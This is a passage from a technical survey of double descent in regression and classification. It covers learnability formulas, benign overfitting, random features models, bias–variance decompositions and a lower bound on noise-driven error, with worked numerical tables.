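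Classical bounds on the test error of such classifiers use the margin, and Deng and colleagues show that these bounds can fail to match the shape of the test error curve. When the useful features come first, the test error falls beyond the threshold and then rises again. The normalised margin in the bound changes steadily in one direction, so it cannot be used to find the best model size.

Kini and Thrampoulidis compared the two losses on curves of this kind. They draw three conclusions:

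- Below the separability threshold, the error rates are almost indistinguishable.
- When p exceeds n, the logistic loss is always better in their examples.
- The logistic error is much less sensitive to the model size, even around its own threshold.

The table agrees with them except close to the separability threshold, where the error of least squares is five percentage points lower. Neither loss always gives the lower minimum error. In their logistic-label examples, the logistic loss had the lower minimum error when the usefulness of successive features declined gradually, and least squares did when it declined fast.

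Both papers also examine whether more data can hurt a classifier. Kini and Thrampoulidis find that it can with least squares and equally useful features. With D available features, a model that uses about D/2 of them has a lower error with D/5 examples than with 3D/5, which is close to its threshold. Deng and colleagues find that with the logistic loss and equally useful features, more data help at every model size. They report harm only when the features decline in usefulness, in which case a model with about 0.4D features does best with D/3 examples and worst with D.

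That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra examples. In the model of declining usefulness, the share of the signal in the first p features is 1 − (1 + p/n)⁻², which depends on n as well as p. At p = 0.4D, these features contain 79% of the signal when n = D/3 but only 49% when n = D, so the learner with more data has a harder problem.

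## Unequal features and where the lowest error falls

With isotropic features, the inputs vary equally in every direction, and the error of very large models approaches that of ignoring the data. Real features are rarely isotropic. Neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, for example, so a few directions account for most of the variation in a set of images. When some directions vary more than others, the error also depends on which of them β lies along, and the lowest error can occur far beyond the threshold.

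Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalue s_j is the variance of the inputs along direction j. (The eigenvalues a_i in the earlier calculation described one training set, whereas the s_j describe the distribution it was drawn from.) The component of β along direction j is β_j, and it contributes s_jβ_j² to the variance of the labels.

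### A recipe for any covariance

The calculation has two steps. First, solve for the number κ ≥ 0 in

κ · (1 − (1/n) Σ s_j/(s_j + κ)) = λ,

where the sum runs over all p directions. Then

test error = (κ² Σ s_jβ_j²/(s_j + κ)² + σ²) / (1 − (1/n) Σ s_j²/(s_j + κ)²).

Both formulas are easier to read in terms of L_j = s_j/(s_j + κ), which *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) calls the learnability of direction j. L_j lies between 0 and 1, and the test error is [Σ_j (1 − L_j)² s_j β_j² + σ²] / [1 − (1/n) Σ_j L_j²].

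A short argument, though not a proof, shows where the recipe comes from. At the minimum of the training objective, the derivative with respect to the weights is zero, so

λw = average over the training examples of x(y − x·w).

The model has already adjusted to each training example, so the error y − x·w is smaller than it would be if that example were new. The replica calculation gave the ratio as 1/(1 + G). For a new example, the weights are independent of x, so the average of x(y − x·w) along direction j is s_j(β_j − w_j). If w_j now stands for the weight averaged over training sets,

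λw_j = s_j(β_j − w_j)/(1 + G), and hence w_j = L_jβ_j with κ = λ(1 + G).

So L_j is the fraction of β_j that the fit recovers on average. To find G, we write the predictions on the training set as Hy, where the matrix H depends only on the inputs. The ratio of an example's training error to its error when left out is 1 minus the corresponding diagonal entry of H. The diagonal entries add up to Σ L_j, so 1/(1 + G) = 1 − (1/n) Σ L_j. Multiplying by κ gives the first equation.

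The denominator of the test error comes from the scatter of the weights. Each example's whole prediction error acts as noise on the fit, not just the error in its label. If V is the test error, direction j adds L_j²V/n to the variance of the predictions, so

V = σ² + Σ (1 − L_j)²s_jβ_j² + V · (1/n) Σ L_j².

Solving for V gives the formula. As (1/n) Σ L_j² approaches 1, each unit of prediction error produces nearly one more unit, and the test error diverges.

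Hastie and colleagues prove the formula for the case without weight decay, assuming the features are linear combinations of independent variables. With high probability, the actual error differs from the formula's by at most a constant times n^(−1/7), provided the ratio p/n stays away from 1 and the eigenvalues stay within fixed bounds.

Sollich had an equivalent equation in 1994. For unequal inputs he redefined the response function as the normalised trace of Σ(A + μI)⁻¹ and found

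G = (1/p) Σ 1/(μ/s_j + α/(1 + G)), with μ = αλ as before.

Substituting κ = λ(1 + G) turns this into the equation for κ. Sollich noted that it generally needs a numerical solution.

### The unused directions as weight decay

Without weight decay, the equation has two kinds of solution. When p is below n, κ is zero, every L_j is 1, and the test error is σ²/(1 − p/n) whatever the covariance. When p is above n, κ is positive and satisfies

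Σ s_j/(s_j + κ) = n.

Simon and colleagues call this a conservation law. The p directions share a total learnability of n, one unit for each example. The law is exact at any size, because without noise the fitted weights are the projection of β onto the n-dimensional span of the inputs, and the trace of such a projection is n.

The value of κ determines how the directions share the units. A direction with s_j far above κ gets almost a full unit, while one far below κ gets only about s_j/κ. Suppose k strong directions get one unit each and many weak ones, whose variances add up to T, share the rest. Then T/κ ≈ n − k, so

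κ ≈ T/(n − k).

The fit recovers the fraction s_j/(s_j + κ) of the weight along a strong direction, the same fraction that ridge regression would recover with unlimited data and weight decay κ. The weak directions therefore act as weight decay on the strong ones, even though λ is zero.

The random features that Skurichina and Duin added to their classifier regularise it for the same reason. Together, many weak features add nearly a multiple of the identity matrix to XXᵀ. Han and Xu (2023), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, point out that this argument bounds the error only up to unspecified constants, whereas κ is exact to leading order. They prove that the whole distribution of the minimum-norm weights, not just their mean squared error, matches that of a ridge estimator with penalty κ in a simpler problem.

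For isotropic features, all s_j are 1 and the condition is p/(1 + κ) = n, so κ = γ − 1. Every L_j equals 1/γ, and the recipe gives

test error = ((1 − 1/γ)²‖β‖² + σ²)/(1 − 1/γ) = (1 − 1/γ)‖β‖² + σ²γ/(γ − 1).

Subtracting σ² gives the isotropic formula again.

For given n and p above the threshold, isotropic features amplify noise the least, because the L_j add up to n and the sum of their squares is smallest, at n²/p, when they are all equal. Unequal features can therefore have a lower total error only by losing less of the signal.

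### A few strong directions and many weak ones

Take p = 1,000 directions, of which 50 are strong with variance 1 and 950 are weak with variance 0.01. Let the noise variance be 0.2 and scale β so that the signal contributes a variance of 1 to the labels, which makes the error of ignoring the data 1.2. There is no weight decay, so κ solves

50/(1 + κ) + 9.5/(0.01 + κ) = n.

The table gives the test error when β lies entirely on the strong directions, when it lies entirely on the weak ones, and when all 1,000 directions have equal variance.

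| n | κ | β on strong | β on weak | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 2.04 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 1.83 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.31 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 600 | 0.007 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 800 | 0.003 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(The column for κ refers to the unequal features.)

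The infinite peak stays at n = 1,000 in all three cases, because it depends only on the number of directions with nonzero variance, but the minimum before it moves. With equal variances, the minimum is at about 553 examples. With β on the strong directions, it is at about 210, where the error is 0.31. At that point the fit has recovered 95% of the strong weights, and the learnability added by further examples goes to the weak directions, which contain only noise. The error doesn't fall below 0.31 again until about 2,800 examples.

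With β on the weak directions, the minimum is at about 600 examples and is much shallower. There is also another peak, with an error of about 2.07, near n = 58, where there are about as many examples as strong directions. There, the fit uses the strong directions to explain labels that depend on the weak ones. The weak signal acts as noise when estimating the strong weights, as omitted features did in the Gaussian model. The peak would therefore remain without label noise, with an error of about 1.7, compared with 1 for ignoring the data.

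The error in that column rises from the very first example. Simon and colleagues derive a condition for this. If the target lies along a single direction i and the labels have no noise, a few examples are worse than none whenever

s_i < Σ s_j² / (2 Σ s_j).

Here the right-hand side is 0.42, far above the weak variance of 0.01. They distinguish this early rise from double descent because it can happen with any spectrum.

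Canatar and colleagues tested the same formula on real images using kernel regression, which is linear regression on a long, often infinite, list of nonlinear features. They computed the s_j and β_j numerically from the dataset. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones for telling handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but more of the 0-or-1 target lay along the strong directions, and the error on that task fell faster. When they added label noise of variance 0.5 to an image task with a different kernel, the learning curve had a peak, which came entirely from the variance part of the error.

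### Three ways to add features

Adding features changes the spectrum as well as p, so the shape of a feature curve depends on which features are added. Hastie and colleagues work through several cases.

If β is spread evenly over the directions, the error behaves much as it does for isotropic features. The part of the excess error due to lost signal simplifies to κ‖β‖²/γ. This part is never larger than for isotropic features with the same average variance, while the noise term is never smaller. As γ grows, the error again approaches that of a predictor that ignores the data.

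Larger models can capture signal that smaller ones omit. Hastie and colleagues assume that the features are isotropic and that a model with p of them omits a share (1 + γ)^(−a) of the signal, where a determines how quickly this share shrinks. This is the large-size version of the Gaussian model with omitted features, and the omitted part again counts as noise. The table shows the lowest excess error on each side of the threshold, calculated from their formula with a total signal strength of 5 and σ² = 1. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 5.

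| a | Best with γ < 1 | Best with γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 at γ = 0 | 4.62 at γ ≈ 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.59 at γ ≈ 0.2 | 4.09 at γ ≈ 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.22 at γ ≈ 0.4 | 3.52 at γ ≈ 1.9 |

When the omitted share shrinks slowly, the lowest error falls beyond the threshold. Hastie and colleagues show that this always happens if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, because then no model below the threshold beats ignoring the data. But the gain in the first row is only 8%, and the largest models still do no better than ignoring the data, since the features remain isotropic. With a = 5, the first few features carry most of the signal, so a small model has a much lower error.

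The error keeps falling only when extra features say more about what the model already needs to know. Hastie and colleagues capture this with a latent-space model. The label depends on d hidden variables z, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them:

y = θ·z + ξ, x_j = w_j·z + u_j.

Here ξ and the u_j are independent noise, each u_j has variance 1, and each w_j has length 1. If the w_j cover the d hidden dimensions evenly, the covariance matrix of the features has d strong directions, each with variance 1 + p/d, and p − d weak ones with variance 1. β lies entirely in the span of the strong directions, whose variance grows with every added feature.

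The table shows the recipe's results for d = 20 hidden variables, n = 400 examples, ‖θ‖ = 1 and ξ = 0. With these values, ignoring the data gives an error of 1.

| p | γ | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 190 | 0.475 | 0.18 |
| 360 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 1 | infinite |
| 440 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.015 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.005 |

Past the threshold, the error falls steadily towards a limit of about 0.0026. The best model below the threshold, with 190 features, has an error of 0.18, about 70 times the limit. The simulations of Hastie and colleagues, averaged over 100 runs, match their analytical curves for this model.

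The labels here are exact functions of z, so all the effective noise arises because the features measure z imperfectly. Its variance is 1/(1 + p/d), which shrinks as more measurements average out the u_j. The error still does not reach zero, because the weak directions raise κ in proportion to p, as fast as the strong variances grow. In the limit the fit shrinks the strong weights by the fixed fraction d/n, or 5%, and 0.05² accounts for nearly all the remaining error. This built-in shrinkage can be all the regularization the problem needs, and Hastie and colleagues find that the best explicit weight decay is close to zero at large p.

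### Benign overfitting

The minimum-norm solution fits the noise in every label exactly, yet in the latent-space model this hardly matters. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked which covariance matrices allow such a fit to predict almost as well as the best possible weights. Their answer uses two effective ranks of the tail of the spectrum, meaning the directions after the first k:

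- r_k = (sum of the tail variances) / (largest tail variance)
- R_k = (sum of the tail variances)² / (sum of their squares)

Both equal the number of tail directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if the variances are uneven. Take the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. If k is well below n, the excess error caused by noise is, up to constant factors,

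σ² · (k/n + n/R_k).

The recipe gives the same expression. Each strong direction has L_j ≈ 1 and adds 1/n to (1/n) Σ L_j², for a total of k/n. Each weak direction has L_j ≈ s_j/κ with κ ≈ T/n, and together the weak directions add n Σ s_j²/T² = n/R_k. The term k/n is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples. The term n/R_k is the error from fitting label noise with the weak directions. It is small if there are many more weak directions than examples and none of them dominates, because the noise is then spread over many directions that barely affect predictions.

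The fit must also preserve the signal, so Bartlett and colleagues require r_0, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with n. This keeps κ well below the largest variance.

For example, with 1,000 examples, 50 strong directions of variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions whose variances total 1, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.01, and κ is about 0.001. The model fits all 1,000 noisy labels exactly, yet the noise raises the test error by only about 6% of σ². Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, call weak directions of this kind junk features.

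Isotropic features with 100 parameters per example amplify noise even less, by 1/(γ − 1), or about 1%. But they lose 99% of the signal. So whether overfitting there counts as benign depends on the standard of comparison. Bartlett and colleagues compare the fit with the best possible weights, and by that standard it fails badly. Zhou and colleagues instead compare it with the best ridge regression on the same data. They show that the ratio of the two test errors is at most

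1 / (1 − (1/n) Σ L_j²), with the L_j taken at λ = 0.

The bound holds because increasing λ increases κ, which can only increase the numerator of the test error, and the denominator never exceeds 1. The best ridge error is therefore at least the numerator at λ = 0. For isotropic features the bound is γ/(γ − 1), which is close to 1 when γ is large. The exact fit then has almost the same error as the best ridge fit, because ridge regression can't learn much from so few examples either.

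When the spectrum is infinite and stays fixed as n grows, the model fits every training set exactly, and its test error on pure noise is the same factor times σ².

| Variance of direction j | Factor for large n | Type of overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(j · ln²(j + 1)) | tends to 1 | benign |
| j^(−a), with a > 1 | tends to a | tempered |
| e^(−j) | about n | catastrophic |

Zhou and colleagues show that the type of overfitting depends on the limit of k/r_k as k grows: benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is finite and positive, and catastrophic if it is infinite. Only a narrow group of fixed infinite spectra is benign. For variances of the form j^(−a) ln^(−b)(j + 1), Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only if a = 1 and b > 1, so that the sum of the variances barely converges. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve with finitely many directions. Even if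 the variances fall exponentially, adding a little isotropic noise to the inputs makes overfitting benign when p is much larger than n, provided the total variance of the added noise is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

Benign overfitting and double descent are therefore separate properties. Double descent occurs even with isotropic features, where the exact fit never comes close to the best weights. Benign overfitting concerns the error of a single exact fit, whether or not the error curve has a peak.

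### Spectra without a peak

Simon and colleagues trace the peak to a sharp drop in the variances around direction n. The n units of learnability then go almost entirely to the first n directions, (1/n) Σ L_j² approaches 1, and the noise factor becomes very large. With isotropic features, the drop comes after the last direction, at p. With 50 strong directions and 950 weak ones, the variances drop moderately after the fiftieth direction and completely after the thousandth, and the column for β on the weak directions has a peak near each drop. The variances j^(−a) have no sharp drop. Their noise factor stays near a for every large n, so noise increases the error but produces no peak.

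A learner can also remove the weak directions. Principal component regression finds the k directions along which the inputs vary most and runs least squares on those alone. If the learner knew the true directions, the test error would be

(signal on the omitted directions + σ²) / (1 − k/n) for k < n.

The total number of features p does not appear in the formula, so the error does not peak at n = p. In the example with β on the strong directions and k = 50, the error is 0.27 at n = 200 and 0.21 at n = 1,000, where the minimum-norm error is infinite. In practice the learner estimates the directions from the training inputs, which makes the fit somewhat worse. The peak is still absent because it comes from directions in which the training inputs have tiny eigenvalues, and the method discards those directions. Choosing k close to n brings the peak back. If β lies on the weak directions, the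 method learns nothing, and its error is above 1.2 at every n.

Sometimes the features themselves have a low effective rank. In *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) study echo-state networks, which read a sequence one step at a time into a fixed, random recurrent network. Training fits only the weights on the network's final state. They show that a linear echo-state network is equivalent to ridge regression on the sequence itself, with a covariance that gives older inputs exponentially less weight. In their simulations, the test error of a random projection has a clear peak where the number of features equals the number of examples. The linear echo-state network has no peak there, because adding units does not add directions with appreciable variance.

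They explain this by the low rank of the weighted covariance, since the weights of old inputs are zero to within numerical precision. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, exponentially falling variances are the catastrophic case in the table above, so the peak's absence depends on rounding or a small positive λ. Even a very small λ is enough. If each step back in time halves the variance and λ = 10⁻⁶, only about 20 directions exceed λ, and with several hundred examples the noise factor is close to 1.

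The peak has the same causes outside regression on random features. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstruct maps of sea surface temperature, with 44,219 grid points each, from a few sensors. They approximate each map by a weighted sum of 100 typical patterns and estimate the weights from the sensor readings, so sensors correspond to examples and patterns to parameters. They ran all 16 combinations of four choices: how to place the sensors, whether to add measurement noise, whether the maps contain anything beyond the 100 patterns, and whether to regularise the estimate. Without regularisation, the error spiked, usually near 100 sensors, whenever there was noise or an omitted pattern. With neither, 100 or more sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. Regularisation removed the spike in every case. Klishin and colleagues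 identify using as many sensors as patterns, a common practice, as the worst possible choice.

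## Features made by a random nonlinear layer, and curves with several peaks

In linear regression on raw inputs, adding a parameter means adding an input. A random layer separates the two. The inputs x have d independent standard normal entries and the labels are y = x·β + ε, as before. A fixed layer turns each input into p features,

z_j = φ(θ_j·x/√d) for j = 1, …, p,

where each θ_j is a random vector of length √d and φ is a nonlinear function, called the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, φ(h) = max(h, 0). Training fits only the p weights on the features, by least squares or ridge regression. This is the random features model, which is also a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Its width p can vary while the task stays the same.

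Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error exactly in the limit where p, n and d grow together with p/d and n/d fixed. (They write N for p.)

### The nonlinearity as a linear part plus noise

For a random θ_j, the number h = θ_j·x/√d is close to standard normal. The activation then splits in the same way as the yes-or-no labels did:

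φ(h) = μ₀ + μ₁h + μ⋆r.

Here μ₀ is the mean of φ(h), μ₁ is the mean of hφ(h), and the remainder r has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with h. For the ReLU, μ₁ = ½ and μ⋆² = ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091.

As with those labels, r is not real noise, but Mei and Montanari find that replacing it with independent normal noise does not change the limiting test error. Two random vectors θ_j are nearly perpendicular, so the values of h for two features have a correlation of order 1/√d. The remainders have no linear part, so their correlation is only of order 1/d.

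After the replacement, each feature is a noisy measurement of a random combination of the d inputs. That is the latent-space model of the previous section, except that the number of hidden variables now grows with n. What matters about the activation is the ratio of noise to signal in a feature,

c = μ⋆²/μ₁²,

which is 0.36 for the ReLU.

### The double descent curve

With finitely many noisy features, even the best weights miss part of the signal. Let U(t) be the share they miss when there are t = p/d features per input. Recovering the d inputs from p noisy features is itself a regression, in which features play the part of examples and inputs the part of parameters. With noise variance c and the best weight decay, the response function gives U = cG, so U solves

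(1 − U)(1 + c/U) = t.

For the ReLU, U is 1 with no features, 0.45 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 3.

Without weight decay, Mei and Montanari's formula is a ratio of long polynomials, but it simplifies to

- for p < n: test error = (σ² + U(p/d)‖β‖²) / (1 − p/n)
- for p > n: test error = E∞ + (σ² + U(n/d)‖β‖²) / (p/n − 1)

where E∞ is the test error of a very wide model. With U short for U(n/d),

E∞ = (σ² + U²‖β‖²) / (1 − (1 − U)²d/n).

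The first line is the large-size form of the Gaussian theorem with omitted features, so the error again peaks at p = n even when the labels are exact. The table shows the excess error for the ReLU with n = 3d and ‖β‖² = 1.

| p/n | σ² = 0 | σ² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 3.43 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 3.54 |
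| 2 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| very large | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The error falls, peaks and falls again, and the widest model has the lowest error. Mei and Montanari prove that the error keeps decreasing as the layer widens beyond the threshold. With isotropic inputs and no random layer, the error of large models climbed back to that of a model that ignores the data, because each new parameter added a new unknown. With a random layer, each new feature is another measurement of the same d inputs. Mei and Montanari also point out that this curve doesn't require assuming a pattern of omitted features, since a narrow layer loses information by itself.

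Their theorem keeps the weight decay λ fixed while the sizes grow, and only then lets λ go to zero. They conjecture that the minimum-norm solution has the same limit. Their simulations with λ = 10⁻⁸, ReLU activations, n = 3d and exact labels agree closely with the formula.

### When very wide models need no weight decay

Ridge regression's predictions depend on the features only through the inner products of the inputs' feature vectors. In a very wide layer, the average of z_j(x)z_j(x′) over features approaches μ₀² + μ₁² x·x′/d, plus μ⋆² when x and x′ are the same input. The constant μ₀² has no effect in the limit, and the remaining terms give the same predictions as ridge regression on the d raw inputs with a weight decay of c, in the earlier convention where the best weight decay was σ²/‖β‖². Mei and Montanari call this effect self-induced regularisation.

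If c is already larger than σ²/‖β‖², any explicit weight decay makes matters worse, and the best very wide model fits the training data almost exactly. If c is smaller, some weight decay helps. The critical signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

1/c = μ₁²/μ⋆²,

or about 2.75 for the ReLU. Mei and Montanari write it as a function of n/d as well, but n/d cancels. Their plots for the ReLU with n = 10d have one case on each side. At a ratio of 5 the best λ is vanishingly small, and at a ratio of 1/10 it is clearly positive.

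The same argument limits what the nonlinear layer can achieve. In the table's last row, the noisy labels give an excess error of 0.092, while ridge regression on the raw inputs with the best weight decay gives 0.087. If the teacher has a nonlinear part, Mei and Montanari show, for a broad class of random nonlinear functions, that the model treats that part as label noise and never learns it at any width proportional to d. They tested this with 300 examples and 100 inputs, using three teachers:

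- x₁ plus label noise of variance 0.5
- x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 without noise
- x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise

The nonlinear parts also have variance 0.5, and the three test error curves nearly coincided.

### The hidden manifold model

The same equations describe a different situation if one changes which vector the learner observes. In the hidden manifold model, the labels depend on a short random vector of d hidden variables, and the learner sees only the p numbers that a random nonlinear layer computes from it. The data then lie near a d-dimensional surface in a p-dimensional space, as images are thought to do. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* solves both versions together with the replica method, for any convex loss and a wide class of first-layer weights.

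The solution also replaces r by noise for losses other than squared error. In simulations of logistic regression with d = 200, the original features and the linear-plus-noise features gave the same errors. With very little weight decay, the error with the logistic loss peaks at the separability threshold, which is at p/n = ½ when n is much smaller than d. The threshold moves to a smaller p/n as n/d grows, because the labels and the features then share more structure. With n = 3d, a sign activation, a yes-or-no teacher and the best weight decay, very wide models have error rates of about 17% with squared error and 16% with the logistic loss. Perpendicular first-layer vectors do better than independent ones and approach the wide limit with fewer features.

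When the hidden dimension d is small compared with n, a linear classifier generalises well even if p exceeds n. When d is large, the observed features look almost like independent noise and the error rate is high.

### Which term contains the peak

The random layer adds a source of randomness, and authors disagree about whether to count its effect as bias or variance. Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise, as Hastie and colleagues do, so error from an unlucky draw of the layer counts as bias. By this definition both bias and variance are infinite at p = n, whereas in plain linear regression only the variance is.

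d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, remove the sources one at a time. They average over the label noise, then over the layer, then over the training inputs, and record how much variance each step removes. The first two parts diverge at the threshold. The sampling part and the remaining bias have only a kink there, and both stay constant beyond it.

The result of such a sequence depends on its order. Suppose a prediction is the product of two random signs, one set by the layer and one by the data, so its variance is 1. Averaging over the layer first gives 0 for any fixed data, so all the variance seems to come from the layer. Averaging over the data first also gives 0 for any fixed layer, so all the variance seems to come from the data.

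Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid the choice by using the analysis of variance. It has one term for the variance each source explains alone, and one for the variance each combination of sources explains only jointly. In the example, all of the variance comes from the interaction between the layer and the data. They prove that this is the only decomposition that treats all sources alike and adds up correctly for every subset of them.

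The table applies five definitions to one case, the ReLU with n = 3d, σ² = 0.2 and p = 1.1n, where the excess error is 3.54. The numbers come from Adlam and Pennington's formulas, with the constant μ₀ removed from the features.

| Definition | Parts of the excess error |
|---|---|
| Average over label noise only | variance 2.06, bias 1.48 |
| Noise, then layer, then data | noise 2.06, layer 1.45, data 0.01, bias 0.02 |
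| Layer averaged out first, then data | layer 3.45, data 0.07, bias 0.02 |
| Data averaged out first, then layer | data 3.41, layer 0.11, bias 0.02 |
| Symmetric | layer–data–noise 2.00, layer–data 1.34, layer 0.11, data–noise 0.06, data 0.01, bias 0.02 |

Neal and colleagues had earlier used the third definition and called the large part "variance due to optimization". In the symmetric split, only the two terms that combine layer and data diverge. One of them does not involve label noise, so the peak remains even with exact labels, and noise makes it worse. *What Causes the Test Error?* (Lin and Dobriban, 2020) independently reached the same conclusion for a linear first layer with perpendicular rows, so the interaction between layer and data does not require a nonlinearity. A linear layer with fewer features than inputs also loses part of the signal.

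The formula for p > n separates the same parts. The term with p/n − 1 in its denominator contains everything that involves the layer, and E∞ contains the rest. Averaging the predictions of K models with the same data and independent layers divides the first term by K and leaves E∞ unchanged. An infinite ensemble therefore has the same error at every width beyond the threshold, as d'Ascoli and colleagues found. If p already exceeds n, one model with K times as many features does slightly better than K separate models, because (Kp/n − 1)/(p/n − 1) is larger than K. Below the threshold the ensemble can do better, since widening a model can move it onto the peak. The ensemble also takes less computation to fit.

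### Two peaks on one learning curve

The learning curve can have a peak at n = d, whereas nothing special happens on the feature curve at p = d. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) found peaks at both n = d and n = p on the same learning curve.

The formula for p > n has one part for each peak. The first part, E∞, is the test error of ridge regression on the d raw inputs. It would diverge at n = d if the built-in weight decay c were zero, but the nonlinearity keeps c positive and flattens this linear peak, which is visible only when c is small and the labels are very noisy. The second part diverges at n = p for any nonlinear activation.

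Tanh is almost linear near zero. d'Ascoli and colleagues measure an activation's linearity by the linear share of a feature's variance. This share is about 0.92 for tanh, so c is about 0.087. The table gives the excess error for p = 10d, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 5.

| n/d | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 10 | infinite | infinite |
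| 20 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

With tanh, the error has two peaks. With the ReLU, c is four times larger and the first peak disappears. Despite the name "triple descent", the error does not fall before the first peak here, and d'Ascoli and colleagues note that it usually does not.

The linear peak comes entirely from label noise and disappears if the labels are exact. Averaging over random layers hardly reduces it, because it does not depend on the layer, and a little weight decay has little effect, because c already acts as weight decay. Both methods work well on the peak at n = p. If the activation is exactly linear, c is zero and the peak at n = p vanishes as soon as p exceeds d, since the additional features are only linear combinations of the same d inputs.

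### Peaks caused by zeros in the data

The linear peak can split into several when the inputs have groups of strong and weak directions, as in the previous section. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* that several peaks can also appear when the training examples differ in which directions they vary along at all.

Suppose there are 120 examples. Half vary along all p features. The other half vary only along the first p/3 features and are zero on the rest, so they constrain only the first p/3 weights.

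- At p = 90, the restricted examples determine the first 30 weights by ordinary least squares. The other 60 weights have to fit the 60 unrestricted examples exactly, and an exact fit is barely possible. The error is infinite.
- At p = 120, the 60 restricted examples still overdetermine the first 40 weights, and the other 80 weights can fit the unrestricted examples easily. There is no peak, although p = n.
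- At p = 180, the first 60 weights can just fit the 60 restricted examples. The error is infinite again, and the model fits every label for the first time.

Huang and colleagues give a general rule for where the variance peaks. Their rule uses a graph that links each example to every direction along which it varies, and pairs off as many linked examples and directions as possible. The variance peaks where some part of this pairing has no spare examples or directions. In the example above, that happens when the 60 unrestricted examples have exactly 60 directions to themselves, and again when the 60 restricted ones have exactly 60 directions available. The theorem covers Gaussian inputs whose covariance matrices share their eigenvectors, with a weight decay that shrinks to zero. If every example varies along every direction, however unequally, only the peak at p = n remains.

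Correlated examples can create the same structure. Huang and colleagues enlarged a training set with five copies of each example, randomly permuting the features within blocks of two or three. The original data gave one peak, and the enlarged data gave several. They also found two peaks when they pooled real gene expression data with a generative model's synthetic samples, which tend to vary along fewer directions than real data.

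### A lower bound on the error from label noise

These examples raise the question of how general the peak at p = n is. The exact formulas assume particular distributions. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves instead that, without weight decay, label noise contributes on average at least

- σ² · p/(n + 1 − p) for p ≤ n
- σ² · n/(p + 1 − n) for p ≥ n

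to the excess error, whatever the features. At p = n the bound is nσ², so with 1,000 examples the mean error is at least 1,000 times the noise variance. Designing better features cannot avoid this.

The second half follows from the perpendicular parts used in the Gaussian calculation. Rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated with equal variance can only reduce the noise term. The noise term is then σ² times the sum of 1/‖r‖² over examples, where r is the part of one input perpendicular to the other n − 1. Those inputs span n − 1 dimensions, and a new input has mean square 1 along each of the remaining p − n + 1, so the mean of ‖r‖² is p − n + 1 for any distribution. The mean of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the mean, so each 1/‖r‖² has mean at least 1/(p − n + 1), and adding up the n terms gives the bound. The half for p ≤ n adapts an earlier result by Mourtada.

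The Gaussian formula has n/(p − 1 − n) where the bound has n/(p + 1 − n). For 40 examples and 60 features, these fractions are 2.11 and 1.90, and they agree in the large-size limit. In the random features model, the layer–data–noise term equals the limiting bound σ²/(p/n − 1), and the data–noise term is added to it.

Holzmüller assumes independent examples from one distribution, and also that

- the labels have finite mean square
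- the noise variance is at least σ² at every input, though it may differ between inputs
- the features have finite mean squared length
- no feature is a fixed linear combination of the others
- the n × p feature matrix has full rank with probability one.

The last condition is the restrictive one. Holzmüller proves it for polynomial features and random Fourier features, provided the inputs have a density. It also holds for random deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh, as long as no single input value has positive probability. It can fail for the ReLU, because if all the weights and inputs are positive, the layer is linear and its features have rank at most d. This is extremely unlikely for a wide layer, but the theorem requires a probability of zero.

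The data with zeros violate the condition much more seriously. In the case with 120 examples, the feature matrix at p = 120 has rank 100, because the restricted examples span only 40 directions. The bound does not apply there, and the error at p = n is finite.

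## Weight decay and early stopping

Holzmüller's lower bound applies to fits without weight decay that match the training labels as closely as possible. Weight decay and early stopping, which ends gradient descent before it converges, both avoid this bound. In the linear model, they do so by limiting how far the weights move along directions in which the training inputs barely vary.

### The best weight decay

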